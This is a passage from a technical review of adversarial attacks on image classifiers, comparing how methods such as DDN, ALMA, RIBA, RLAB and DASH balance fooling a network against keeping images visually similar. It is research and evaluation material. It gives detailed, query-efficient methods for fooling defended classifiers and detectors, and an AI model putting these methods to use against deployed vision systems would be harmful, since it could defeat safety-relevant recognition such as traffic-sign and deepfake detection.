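|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one fixed c | 99.8% | 0.173 | 100% | 0.986 | 48 |
| Weighted sum, 4 values of c | 100% | 0.192 | 100% | 1.581 | 63 |
| Weighted sum, 9 values of c | 100% | 0.154 | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 |
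| DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 |

On ImageNet, the fixed weight produced perturbations more than twice as large as those from the full search. The fixed weight's short run can't fully explain this, because DDN did better than both in 100 steps. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than ten minutes and the full search more than 35 hours. On handwritten digits, the full search did slightly better, with a mean perturbation size of 1.40 against 1.46 for DDN at 100 steps.

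DDN also uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which gave Carlini and Wagner their worst results. The loss does no harm in DDN because every step has a set length, whatever the size of the gradient. This supports the claim that much of the trouble with combined objectives comes from scale. It is weaker support for adding the goals together, since DDN doesn't add them.

### Changing the weight at every step

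Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, keep the sum and adjust its weight as the attack runs. Their method, ALMA, minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(m, ρ, μ)

D is any differentiable distance between images. The margin m is the true class's lead over the best other class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that the scale of the logits doesn't matter. The margin is positive while the image is classified correctly and becomes negative once it is misclassified. P is a penalty that rises with m, μ is the slope of P at the decision boundary, and ρ controls how sharply P curves.

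The multiplier μ has the same role as c. At each step, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current margin and moves μ towards it. When μ and ρ are both 1, the slope of the penalty that Rony and colleagues use is 2.125 if the image still has the right label with m at 0.5, and 0.44 if it has the wrong label with m at −0.5. In the 1,000-step version, the new μ is 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the slope, so it becomes 1.11 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. The weight on the attack therefore rises while the attack is failing and falls once it has succeeded. If ten steps pass with no success so far and little improvement in the margin, ALMA also raises ρ by 20%.

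An adaptive weight can cause instability. In early versions, each update set the weight μ directly to the new slope, and Rony and colleagues saw μ spike repeatedly. During each spike, the attack term dominated and the perturbation grew. On one handwritten digit, averaging the old and new values of μ reduced the perturbation's final L₂ norm from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA works for several measures of similarity with almost the same settings. For comparison, Rony and colleagues put each distance into Carlini and Wagner's objective and searched over nine weights, with up to 1,000 steps for each. The figures below are median distances averaged over three networks, and lower is better. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

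| Distance and images | Search over 9 weights | ALMA, 100 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour difference, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Colour difference, ImageNet | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | 0.0047 | 0.0247 | 0.0060 |
| LPIPS, ImageNet | 0.0207 | 0.0159 | 0.0113 |

The search ran each image through the network about 5,000 to 6,700 times. ALMA beat it with 1,000 steps in three of the four cases, and on ImageNet 100 steps were enough. The exception was LPIPS on CIFAR-10, where the search was better and 100-step ALMA was about five times worse.

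ALMA's advantage was larger against defended networks. Across four handwritten-digit classifiers, three of them defended, the search over c averaged 40% success on the L₂ norm with about 86,000 passes per image. Its success rate on one of the defended networks was 3%. ALMA fooled all four classifiers on every image in 1,000 steps.

### Weighted sums with a colour distance

The colour difference in that comparison is CIEDE2000, a standard formula that manufacturers use to check displays and printed materials. A difference below 1 is generally invisible, and one between 2 and 10 is noticeable at a glance. Zhao and colleagues replaced the L₂ norm in Carlini and Wagner's objective with CIEDE2000 and called the result PerC-C&W. The right weight depends on the units of the distance, so they had to start the search for it at new values, between 10 and 100 instead of the original attack's 0.1 or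 1.

In one set of runs, every version succeeded on all images. With nine values of the weight and 1,000 steps for each, PerC-C&W produced an average colour difference of 33, compared with 54 for the original attack, although its perturbations had a larger L₂ norm. With three values and 100 steps for each, PerC-C&W's colour difference was 78, worse than the 54 the original attack reached with the longer search.

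Zhao and colleagues' results favoured alternating between the goals instead. Rony and colleagues later found errors in the published code for the alternating attack, PerC-AL, which produced wrong colour differences and wrong gradients. In their ImageNet tests, PerC-AL left a median colour difference of 3.42 after 1,000 steps, against 1.39 for the weighted sum with a full search. An attack that follows wrong gradients is bound to do worse, so this comparison doesn't show that alternating is the weaker method. But these findings remove some of the evidence that it is better.

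Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, tried three measures of similarity in the same kind of objective: SSIM, a score based on squared error, and a learned distance like LPIPS. All three versions fooled the network on every image, so combining the goals did not stop the attack from succeeding. The SSIM version left visible noise along edges, and the researchers judged only the perturbations made with the learned distance to be truly imperceptible.

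### What a fixed weight does

A study of very simple attacks gives a clear picture of a weight that nobody adapts. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, train a single image filter to fool a network on as many photographs as possible. The filter is a small grid of numbers, 3 × 3 for each colour channel. It computes a weighted sum of each pixel's neighbours and adds the result to the pixel. Training minimises

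−(the network's total loss over the training images) + λ‖k‖₂²

where k is the filter. Once trained, the filter works on new images in one pass and needs no gradients.

With λ at 0, the filters succeeded often but heavily damaged the picture. With λ at 0.1, they almost never succeeded. Warnecke and Rieck report that aiming for a chosen success rate or image quality was "practically impossible", because training didn't always produce the same result. They trained filters at many values of λ and kept those with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20, which means a typical pixel error of about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The selected filters still differed slightly, at 19.9 for one network and 20.3 for another. The researchers suspect that this gap explains why the first network's filter worked better on the second network than the second network's own filter did.

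Two features of the objective make λ hard to set. Its attack term is a loss without a hinge, so training can always improve the objective by making the network more wrong on images it already misclassifies. The penalty applies to the filter's values, which are only loosely related to the visible change in a given photograph.

A fixed weight can still work well if something else adapts. Nafi and colleagues used the same two weights on three sets of images, and their attack, DASH, fooled defended networks about 97% to 100% of the time. DASH runs ten standard attacks, blends the resulting images in learned proportions, and passes the blend to another stage that does the same. Gradient descent on the combined objective adjusts only the proportions. Success and SSIM both improved during training, so the combined objective did not make learning unstable here, although DASH has only a few dozen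 numbers to learn.

The balance between attack success and similarity depended on the number of stages as well as the fixed weights. Single-stage DASH fooled one defended CIFAR-100 network on 73% of images, with an SSIM of 0.985. Adding a second stage with the same weights raised success to 100% and lowered SSIM to 0.946. The scale of the similarity measure also matters. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the objective, the images came out slightly worse by both measures. LPIPS distances were about 0.015 where 1 − SSIM was about 0.06, so if the weight stayed the same, the penalty for lost similarity was several times weaker.

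DASH also omits Carlini and Wagner's hinge. Its objective keeps lowering the true class's probability after the label has changed, which Nafi and colleagues acknowledge reduces similarity somewhat. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, DASH had an SSIM of 0.932 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 0.954, and both succeeded on 99.8% of images. After JPEG compression, which removes many faint perturbations, DASH still succeeded on 99.8%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 67.7%. The hinge improves similarity without reducing success only if the attacker knows exactly what input the victim model will receive.

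### The cost of adapting the weight

The main objection to this view is that adjusting the weight for each image takes many evaluations. With gradients, a full search on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 36,000 evaluations. A black-box attacker has to estimate each gradient from queries. Warnecke and Rieck describe the simplest method, which changes one pixel value at a time and needs two queries for each, or 6,144 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. With this method, even a 100-step run of DDN would take over 600,000 queries. Better estimators need far fewer, but QTRL's trained agents average fewer than five queries per image in total.

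An agent trained by reinforcement learning on one fixed reward can't tune λ to each image. If the best λ varies between images as widely as it did for handwritten digits, any single value will be far from right for many of them.

Adapting the weight no longer requires a search, which partly answers the objection. DDN changes the size of the perturbation based only on whether the label is right, and a black-box attacker learns that from every query anyway. Most of the queries go to finding the direction, which any black-box attack has to do. ALMA needs the logits as well as the label, but it updates its multiplier from numbers it has already computed.

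An attacker can also learn DASH's blending proportions once and reuse them. Nafi and colleagues took the proportions learned on one network and used them on others without further training. Average success changed by no more than 3 percentage points, and SSIM by less than 0.02. On a CIFAR-10 network, proportions learned on ImageNet had 98.6% success, compared with 98.7% for those learned on that network. The attacks being blended still used the new network's gradients, though. Nafi and colleagues also built a black-box version from four query-based attacks. It fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 97.8% of images, compared with 95.3% for the best of the four alone, and had a higher SSIM than any of them. Running four attacks on each image presumably takes more queries than running one.

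For a trained agent, the nearest equivalent would be to adjust λ between episodes, raising it when the images change too much and lowering it when attacks fail. This would correct a weight that was wrong for the average image or became wrong as the policy improved, but it would not give each image its own weight. The traffic-sign attack in *The Outline of Deception* also changes a weight during optimisation, but on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the attack is succeeding. DDN and ALMA respond to the outcome at every step, but neither trains a policy, so we can't tell from their results whether the same correction would help an agent with a combined reward, such as the Min Norm agent of Domico and colleagues.

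## The view that similarity should be a limit and not a reward

An attacker who can't find a good similarity weight can replace it with a limit on distortion. The agent then earns reward only for fooling the victim model, and every image must stay within a set distance of the original. The agent may still distort the image to gain confidence, but only up to that limit. Domico and colleagues trained their Max Loss agent under a hard limit of this kind.

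A limit can also select results that no fixed weight selects. Of the four invented perturbations compared earlier, the one with f = 0.70 and an SSIM of 0.93 did not have the highest combined reward at any value of λ. If SSIM must be at least 0.92, the strong perturbation is excluded and this one has the highest f of those that remain. Someone still has to choose the limit, but they can do it by looking at images with different SSIM scores, which is easier than guessing a good λ.

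### Projection onto a budget

The usual way to enforce a limit on a norm is projection, the step that returns an image to the budget in projected gradient descent:

new image = P(old image + step size × gradient of the loss)

where P finds the nearest image inside the budget. For an L∞ budget, P clips each change separately. If the budget is 0.03, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a change of 0.01 stays as it is. For an L₂ budget, P shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor, so a perturbation of size 1.25 with a budget of 1 shrinks to 80% of its size. The L₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, has no such formula. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) points to specialised procedures that find the nearest point instead. None of this involves the victim model, so projection costs a black-box attacker no queries.

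### RIBA

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* builds the limit into the actions, so the agent never leaves the budget and needs no projection. Florian Krone, Elena Hoemann and Sven Hallerbach of the German Aerospace Center call the attack RIBA. It turns an action δ into an image by

x′ = clip(x + ε × tanh(δ), 0, 1)

The tanh function maps any number to one between −1 and 1. With ε at 8/255, an action value of 0.5 raises a pixel value by 3.7 on the scale of 0 to 255, and an action value of 3 raises it by 7.96. No action value raises it by more than 8. The clip keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values.

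The reward contains nothing about similarity:

r = log(probability of the likeliest wrong class) − log(probability of the true class)

The reward is the log probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the true class, so it is positive exactly when the classifier's label is wrong. For an ordinary classifier, this difference equals the gap between the two logits, so the reward has the scale that worked best for Carlini and Wagner. Suppose the probability of the true class falls from 0.98 to 0.97 and that of the most probable wrong class rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The gap between the probabilities changes by 0.02, but the reward rises by 0.70. When Krone and colleagues removed the logarithms, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579.

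Each episode lasts one step. An action is a complete perturbation of the original image, the victim classifies the result, and the episode ends. The next attempt starts from the same original. This simplifies the critic, the network that estimates how much return an action will bring. QTRL needed a target network, a second copy that estimates the return from the next state, but RIBA has no next state. The return is just the reward, and the critic learns by minimising

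(Q(δ) − r)²

over the perturbations it has already tried, where Q(δ) is its estimate. It needs no target network, and a single hidden layer of six units is enough.

The actor, which proposes perturbations, is even simpler. It consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 3,072 pixel values, and draws each perturbation at random from the distributions these define. After every query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so its updates require no additional queries. A further term rewards variety, which keeps the actor from settling on one perturbation too early.

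RIBA trains a new agent for every image and stops at the first wrong label. Its query counts therefore include all of its learning, while QTRL's leave out the training. Krone and colleagues compared it with Square Attack, allowing each attack 10,000 queries per image:

| Victim model and budget | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
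| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

On ImageNet the results are mixed. Square Attack starts from a pattern that suits convolutional networks, and it fools one of them, Inception-v3, on most images within a few dozen queries. RIBA did better on the hard images, with a median of 1,484 queries for the 5% that took it longest, against 2,442 for Square Attack's slowest 5%. On ViT-B/16, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, RIBA had a lower median query count but a higher mean.

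Krone and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples that ranks among the most robust on a public leaderboard. RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 images, with a median of 414 queries. Projected gradient descent, with full access to the gradients and up to 10,000 steps, also fooled it on 18. This is a strong result for a black-box attack, though the sample is small.

In the CIFAR-10 test, Krone and colleagues trained a separate agent from scratch for each of 9,498 images, using the same settings, and every agent succeeded. A reward for attack success alone, within a fixed budget, can evidently be very stable. But each agent had an unusually easy problem, with one state and one step, and Square Attack also succeeded every time without learning. Krone and colleagues didn't train a version with a combined reward, so the results may be due to the short episodes and not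 the limit. They also don't report SSIM or LPIPS, so the perceptual similarity of RIBA's images can't be compared with that of QTRL's.

They add that the tanh formula can't enforce an L₂ limit, and suggest a penalty in the reward for that case. This seems too pessimistic, because rescaling the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit would work, much as DDN rescales at every step.

### RLAB

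*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu et al., 2023) introduced an attack called RLAB. Sarkar et al. (2025) extended it to other kinds of distortion, such as blur and changes in brightness. RLAB repairs the image as it goes, so it might seem to keep similarity out of the reward.

At each step, RLAB divides the image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels. It ranks them by how much adding noise would change the true class's probability, and separately by how much removing earlier noise would change it back. In the 2023 version, the agent chooses only a number N. RLAB adds noise to the N + 1 most sensitive patches and restores the N patches where the noise matters least, so the noise grows by about one patch per step. Once the classifier mislabels the image, a clean-up stage removes any noise the error doesn't depend on.

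Similarity does enter the reward, as an L₂ distance:

r = change in probability dilution / change in L₂ distance

Probability dilution measures how far the victim's confidence has moved from the true class to the others. A step that raises dilution by 0.06 and the distance by 0.3 gets a reward of 0.2, while one that raises them by 0.02 and 0.05 gets 0.4. RLAB's reward therefore combines the two measures, but it divides where others subtract, and it has no λ to tune. However, the ratio becomes enormous when a step leaves the distance almost unchanged. RLAB probably avoids most such cases because it adds noise to more patches than it restores.

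Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the 2025 version of RLAB succeeded on every image, with an average of 178 queries and an average L₂ distance of 2.48. The largest distance was 4.74, just under the limit of 5 that many other attacks use. However, RLAB does not enforce that limit, and with a filter that blanks out pixels, the distance reached 21.2. In a comparison of patch sizes, 32 × 32 pixel patches reduced the queries to 114 but raised the average distance to 63.

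The query counts also presumably include each round of patch tests as a single query. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 12,544 of these small patches, so testing them one at a time would take thousands of queries per step. An attacker who pays for each image sent to the victim would then pay for many more queries than the number reported.

### Why a limit on SSIM is harder to enforce

The images within a norm budget form a ball or a box, so it is easy to find the one nearest to an image outside the budget. The images above an SSIM threshold don't form such a simple shape. With the usual sliding window, a single pixel can belong to 121 overlapping windows, so moving it back towards its original value changes 121 scores at once. No formula gives the nearest allowed image. Nafi and colleagues go further and say that strictly clipping an image to an SSIM budget isn't possible.

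An SSIM limit is easier to enforce than the difficulty of exact projection suggests. The nearest allowed image is hard to find, but shrinking the perturbation enough will produce an allowed one, because SSIM returns to 1 as the perturbation approaches zero. Ten rounds of bisection would find a suitable scale to within a thousandth, without querying the victim model. The resulting attack might be weaker than one from a true projection, but an agent in training needs only a valid image after each action, so this may well be good enough.

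Some researchers have replaced SSIM with a measure that has a proper projection. *Frame the adversary* (2026) limits δᵀMδ, where the matrix M weights some patterns of change more heavily than others. If M is the identity matrix, this is the squared L₂ norm. If M gives every non-zero perturbation a positive size, each perturbation has exactly one nearest allowed perturbation, which an attacker can compute.

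### Splitting SSIM into two parts

SSIM is easier to handle if an attacker sets separate limits on its two fractions, one for brightness and the other for contrast and structure. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) did this in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* On handwritten digits, the limit on contrast and structure mattered far more, so they required the average brightness to stay the same.

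Let a be the original image minus its average brightness and b the altered image minus its own. The second fraction is then

S₂ = 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + C)

where C is a small constant. Requiring S₂ to be at least 1 − ε² and rearranging gives

‖b − ηa‖² ≤ (η² − 1)‖a‖² + ηε²C, with η = 1/(1 − ε²)

This describes a ball, so projection is easy again. (The radius printed in the paper lacks the −1, which must be a mistake, since the ball would then have a large radius even at ε = 0.) The ball is centred on the original picture with its contrast slightly raised, and its radius grows with the original's contrast. If S₂ must be at least 0.99, random noise can have a standard deviation of about 7 when the picture's is 50, but only about 1.6 when the picture's is 10.

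Within the ball, the attack treats the loss as linear, so the best point is the centre plus one full radius in the direction of the gradient. Pochimireddy and colleagues repeat this step until the label changes. They prefer this method to subtracting SSIM from the loss, which has no such direct solution. They also expect subtracting SSIM to cause convergence problems, though they didn't test this.

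On ImageNet, at an average SSIM of about 0.998, their faster version fooled a MobileNetV2 network on every image. Projected gradient descent fooled it on 97.6% of images with an L₂ budget and 92.3% with an L∞ budget. Part of the gap may arise because their attack stops at the first wrong label, so it perturbs easy images only slightly, while an attack with a fixed budget typically perturbs every image by the same amount.

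The limit can also miss heavy damage to one small area, because the formulas use the average and contrast of the whole image. And in the published algorithm, each iteration measures similarity to the previous iteration's result, so several small changes can add up to more than the limit allows.

### Limits that turn into penalties

In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) place limits on the same two fractions but enforce them indirectly, through a multiplier for each limit. The multiplier rises while the image breaks the limit and falls back towards zero once the image meets it. ALMA works similarly, but its multipliers weight the attack instead of similarity. Hameed and György acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the solution.

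On CIFAR-10 they set both limits at 0.99, but against one defended network, 0.65% of the SSIM attack's successful images still had an SSIM below 0.7. The figure for the elastic net attack, which penalises norms, was 4.5%. If only images with an SSIM of at least 0.9 count, the SSIM attack's success rate against this network was 20 points higher than the elastic net attack's.

The same paper tests a cruder method. Hameed and György ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps and, of the images that fooled the network, kept the one with the highest SSIM. When SSIM had to be at least 0.8, this raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points compared with taking the last step. An attacker who discards every image below an SSIM threshold has a hard limit on similarity, and needs no projection or weight to enforce it.

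Nafi and colleagues presented DASH at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. Its objective adds a weighted (1 − SSIM) term, so SSIM works as a penalty, although they describe it as the attack's perturbation constraint. They mention an SSIM threshold only in describing when training ends, and no step after training rejects an image whose SSIM is too low.

The only hard limits in DASH are those of its base attacks, such as the L∞ budget of 7/255, and even these may not hold for the final image. If each stage's budget starts from the previous stage's output, three stages could change a pixel value by as much as 21/255. This would help explain why similarity kept falling as Nafi and colleagues added stages, reaching an SSIM of 0.929 with five stages.

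*ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, combines the two approaches. It clips every image to an L∞ budget and sets a minimum SSIM, but it enforces that minimum through a penalty because SSIM is nonlinear.

A penalty can behave almost like a limit if it is zero inside the allowed region. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used one with LPIPS, maximising

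L(x′) − λ × max(0, d − ε)

where L is the victim's margin of error, d is the LPIPS distance and ε is the limit. This is Carlini and Wagner's hinge applied to the other goal. Similarity costs nothing until the image crosses the limit, and then the cost rises steadily. The attack adjusts λ until the result is inside. Laidlaw and colleagues also built a version with an approximate projection, but they found the penalty version by far the strongest attack at a given level of visibility. It cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

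### Using the whole budget

A limit alone gives an agent no reason to prefer a faint perturbation to a strong one, as long as both are within it. In practice, the agent will often favor the strong one, because when more distortion makes the victim more wrong, the highest reward is at the limit, as in the solution of Pochimireddy and colleagues. Perturbations at the limit can be plainly visible. RIBA reduces this problem by stopping at the first error, but it doesn't search for a smaller perturbation that would also have worked.

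Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, make a related criticism of testing, that a success rate at one preset budget does not distinguish an image on which the network fails after a change of 1/255 from one on which it fails only at 8/255. They recommend finding the smallest change that fools the network on each image, and they offer a general solver for this. The solver accepts almost any differentiable distance without a projection, and it reports how far its answer breaks the limit.

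Supporters of limits can reply that the attacker should tighten the limit until the attack fails. If an attack succeeds at 8/255, the attacker tries 4/255, then 2/255 or 6/255 depending on the result, and a third run finds the smallest limit, in whole 255ths, that works. But a black-box attacker uses many queries on each failure. A successful RIBA run on CIFAR-10 takes about 100 queries on average, while a failed one uses all 10,000.

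Moving the limit during a single run, as DDN does, avoids most of this extra computation. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses the FMN attack, which also adapts its radius as it searches for the smallest perturbation. One run produces a candidate perturbation whose size testers can then compare with several budgets.

An attacker can also shape the limit so that using all of it does less harm. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) sets a separate cap on the change to each pixel value and another on the total change. After every step, the attack clips each change to its cap, restores the valid range of pixel values, and then projects the whole perturbation onto the total cap. The agent still has no reason to use less than the total allowed, but the individual caps keep it from concentrating the whole change in one place.

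A moving limit would be easy to add to RIBA's image formula, where ε is only a multiplier, but it would make the agent's stored rewards out of date. Each stored reward belongs to an action at a particular ε, and the same action produces a different image when ε changes. Either the critic would have to take ε as an input, or the agent would have to discard what it had learned each time the limit moved.

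## The view that the trade-off is partly a product of measurement

Papers on attacks with a distortion budget usually report the success rate at a single budget. Some researchers think this makes the conflict between attack success and perceptual similarity look worse than it is, because a strong attack given the same budget as weaker ones may distort an image far more than it needs to. The measured loss of similarity also depends on the metric, since two metrics can differ on which image is closer to the original.

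### Attacks compared at one budget

Much of the evidence that strong attacks are easier to see comes from transfer attacks, which need larger perturbations than white-box attacks do. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 transfer attacks on ImageNet photographs. They generated the perturbations using a ResNet-50, let every pixel value change by up to 16/255, and tested the resulting images on other networks. For comparison, they ran plain projected gradient descent (PGD), which isn't designed to improve transfer.

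Nearly all 23 attacks left the images less similar to the originals than PGD did. One attack, MI, adds momentum to PGD, so that each step partly repeats the steps before it. Momentum raised the success rate against a DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 85.7% but lowered SSIM from 0.714 to 0.576. The most transferable attacks, in which a trained network generates the perturbation, were also among the most visible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transferring well may conflict with staying hidden.

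Attacks with the same budget can change an image by very different amounts. An L∞ budget doesn't limit how many pixel values change by the full amount. PGD's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 28.1 corresponds to a typical error of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. MI's 24.9 corresponds to nearly 15, close to the budget's maximum of 16.

One attack in the benchmark, DI, was more successful than PGD with almost no loss of similarity as measured by SSIM and LPIPS. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, which keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on one network. It fooled the DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images and a vision transformer on 36.9%, against 79.6% and 21.2% for PGD. Its SSIM was 0.713 and its LPIPS 0.176, against PGD's 0.714 and 0.175. The result depends on the metric, though, because Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the whole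 set of attacked images with the set of originals, nearly doubled, from 34 to 66.

### Attacks compared at equal success

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that the conflict in the benchmark is an artefact of the fixed budget. PGD images look clean at 16/255, but in their tests the attack succeeds only about 32% of the time. A stronger attack at the same budget succeeds more often and distorts the image more, so the comparison mixes differences in success rate and distortion. They prefer to compare how visible the attacks are when both succeed equally often.

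Running each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 gave a curve of success against similarity instead of a single point. The stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% success rate at much smaller budgets, where they also scored better than PGD on the similarity metrics.

To succeed about half the time, the momentum attack (MI-FGSM) needed a perturbation budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. MDCSMEF averages gradients from several points around the current image and takes smaller steps on pixel values where its updates have been large. This is the same effect Szegedy and colleagues had found. The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size, so an attack that finds a better direction can succeed with a smaller perturbation.

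These success rates are averages over eight networks, including the surrogate that the attacker already has. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its average on the seven unseen networks was only about 22%. Two attacks with equal averages may also succeed on different images or against different networks. Neither point undermines the main finding, because the gap between 6/255 and 22/255 is too large for them to explain.

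The finding shows that a stronger attack need not be less stealthy than a weaker one, but the trade-off remains within a single attack. The momentum attack's success rate rose from 42.9% with pixel changes of 16/255 to 49.8% at 22/255, and MDCSMEF's rose from about 50% at 6/255 to 81% at 16/255. PGD's results were never on the Pareto front, so a better attack could improve on them in both success and stealth. An attacker who already has the best available direction for the perturbation can succeed more often only by changing the image more.

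### A penalty on the largest change

Dai and colleagues also tried to move the curves themselves. Their method, ST, keeps the direction that an existing attack computes and changes only how the attack uses it. It maximises

J(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖∞, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where J is the classification loss. ST therefore has both a hard limit and a weighted penalty, and the penalty falls on the largest change to any pixel value.

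The L∞ norm is awkward to penalise directly, because its slope depends only on whichever pixel value has changed the most. ST gets round this with a standard identity:

λ‖δ‖∞ = the largest value of z₁δ₁ + z₂δ₂ + …, over every z with |z₁| + |z₂| + … ≤ λ

Suppose the changes are 5, −3 and 1, and λ is 2. The sum is largest when z puts all its weight on the first change, as (2, 0, 0), and it then equals 10, which is 2 × 5. A second list of numbers, with one entry for each pixel value, can therefore carry the penalty. ST calls this list v and updates it alongside the perturbation:

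1. The existing attack computes its usual direction, u.
2. ST moves the perturbation by a small multiple of u − v, then clips it to the budget.
3. It adds to v a multiple of the new perturbation plus the change that step 2 has just made.
4. If the absolute values in v add up to more than λ, it reduces them all by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they add up to λ.

If a pixel stays far from its original value, its entry in v grows large and pushes the pixel back towards that value. Optimisation researchers call the perturbation the primal variable and v the dual variable, hence "primal-dual".

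Dai and colleagues added ST to seven attacks, each with a budget of 16/255. The table lists results for five of them, first for the original attack and then with ST. MS-SSIM (multi-scale SSIM) repeats the SSIM comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the two images.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% → 32.3% | 0.155 → 0.128 | 0.953 → 0.966 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% → 44.2% | 0.289 → 0.198 | 0.923 → 0.953 |
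| DIM (random resizing) | 57.1% → 57.2% | 0.296 → 0.220 | 0.912 → 0.941 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% → 83.0% | 0.214 → 0.199 | 0.933 → 0.939 |
| OPS | 96.1% → 95.7% | 0.293 → 0.257 | 0.879 → 0.897 |

Across all seven, LPIPS fell by 17% on average and MS-SSIM rose by only 2%. Attack success improved in six cases and fell by 0.4 points in the seventh, OPS, where it was already close to 100%.

ST improves both metrics, but comparing the 17% fall in LPIPS with the 2% rise in MS-SSIM is misleading. LPIPS is 0 for identical images, while MS-SSIM is 1, so a percentage change in MS-SSIM looks small even when much of the damage disappears. MS-SSIM's distance from 1 shrank by about 23% on average, which is more than the fall in LPIPS.

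The penalty applies to the largest change, but that change almost always ends up at the full 16/255 with or without ST. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer pixel values reach the limit with ST, which would remove some of the coloured speckle that strong attacks leave. The PSNR figures fit this, since the typical error of the momentum attack fell from 11.5 steps of brightness to 8.6 with ST. A smaller budget would also reduce the error, but it would reduce success more. Across the whole sweep, the momentum attack did better with ST than without it.

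ST still needs a suitable weight λ. The success rate held steady over a wide range of λ, but when the penalty was too strong, both the perturbation and the success rate collapsed. This happens because the gradient limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. If G is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, a small perturbation whose largest change is s can raise the loss by at most about s × G, while the penalty is s × λ. When λ is greater than G, the penalty for any small perturbation exceeds the gain, so the best choice is to leave the image unchanged. ST uses the attack's own direction instead of the raw gradient, so its threshold is somewhat different, but it fails in the same way as a combined reward whose similarity weight is too high.

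Dai and colleagues also chose the weight separately for each attack, and the best values ranged from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS. They picked the values that gave the best similarity scores on the same 1,000 images they reported results for, which probably makes ST look slightly better than it is. When they built the perturbations on a vision transformer and kept these weights, three of the attacks had an average LPIPS gain of 7%, compared with about 12% for the same three on the ResNet-50. This also supports the view that weights have to adapt to the case.

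### Spreading the same total change

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) also found large gains in similarity with a small drop in success, but for a different budget. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* examines attacks with an L₁ budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. Such attacks tend to change a few pixel values drastically. The researchers kept the budget and added a cap on each individual change.

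In an ImageNet experiment, APGD, a version of projected gradient descent, attacked a ResNet-50. A cap of 4/255 lowered its success rate by about four points, from 89.43% to 85.51%. The median LPIPS distance fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0155 to 0.0049, and DISTS, another distance based on a network's features, fell from 0.0194 to 0.0074.

Tightening the cap to 2/255 lowered success by almost seven more points, even though most of the possible gain in LPIPS had already come from the first cap. This fits a curved Pareto front, where the first improvement in similarity reduces attack success only slightly and later ones reduce it much more.

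Changing the image less doesn't fully explain the gains. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same total change that the capped attack had used. Without the cap, the largest single change was typically 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.016 with it. However, the attack has to apply the cap while it searches, not afterwards. On CIFAR-10, searching under a cap of 16/255 succeeded 92% of the time, while clipping a finished perturbation to the same cap succeeded 47% of the time.

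In one case, the stricter limit raised success. Against a vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation was also allowed in the uncapped attack, so a perfect search could not have done worse without the cap, and the uncapped search must have missed perturbations that would have succeeded. On the ResNet-50, a looser cap of 64/255 also raised success, but by less, and repeating the search five times halved the gap. When a search is this far from optimal, limiting distortion may not reduce success, and an apparent trade-off between two attacks may only reflect how well each one searches.

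Shirian and colleagues note that lower LPIPS and DISTS distances don't establish that people would find the changes harder to see. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own metrics.

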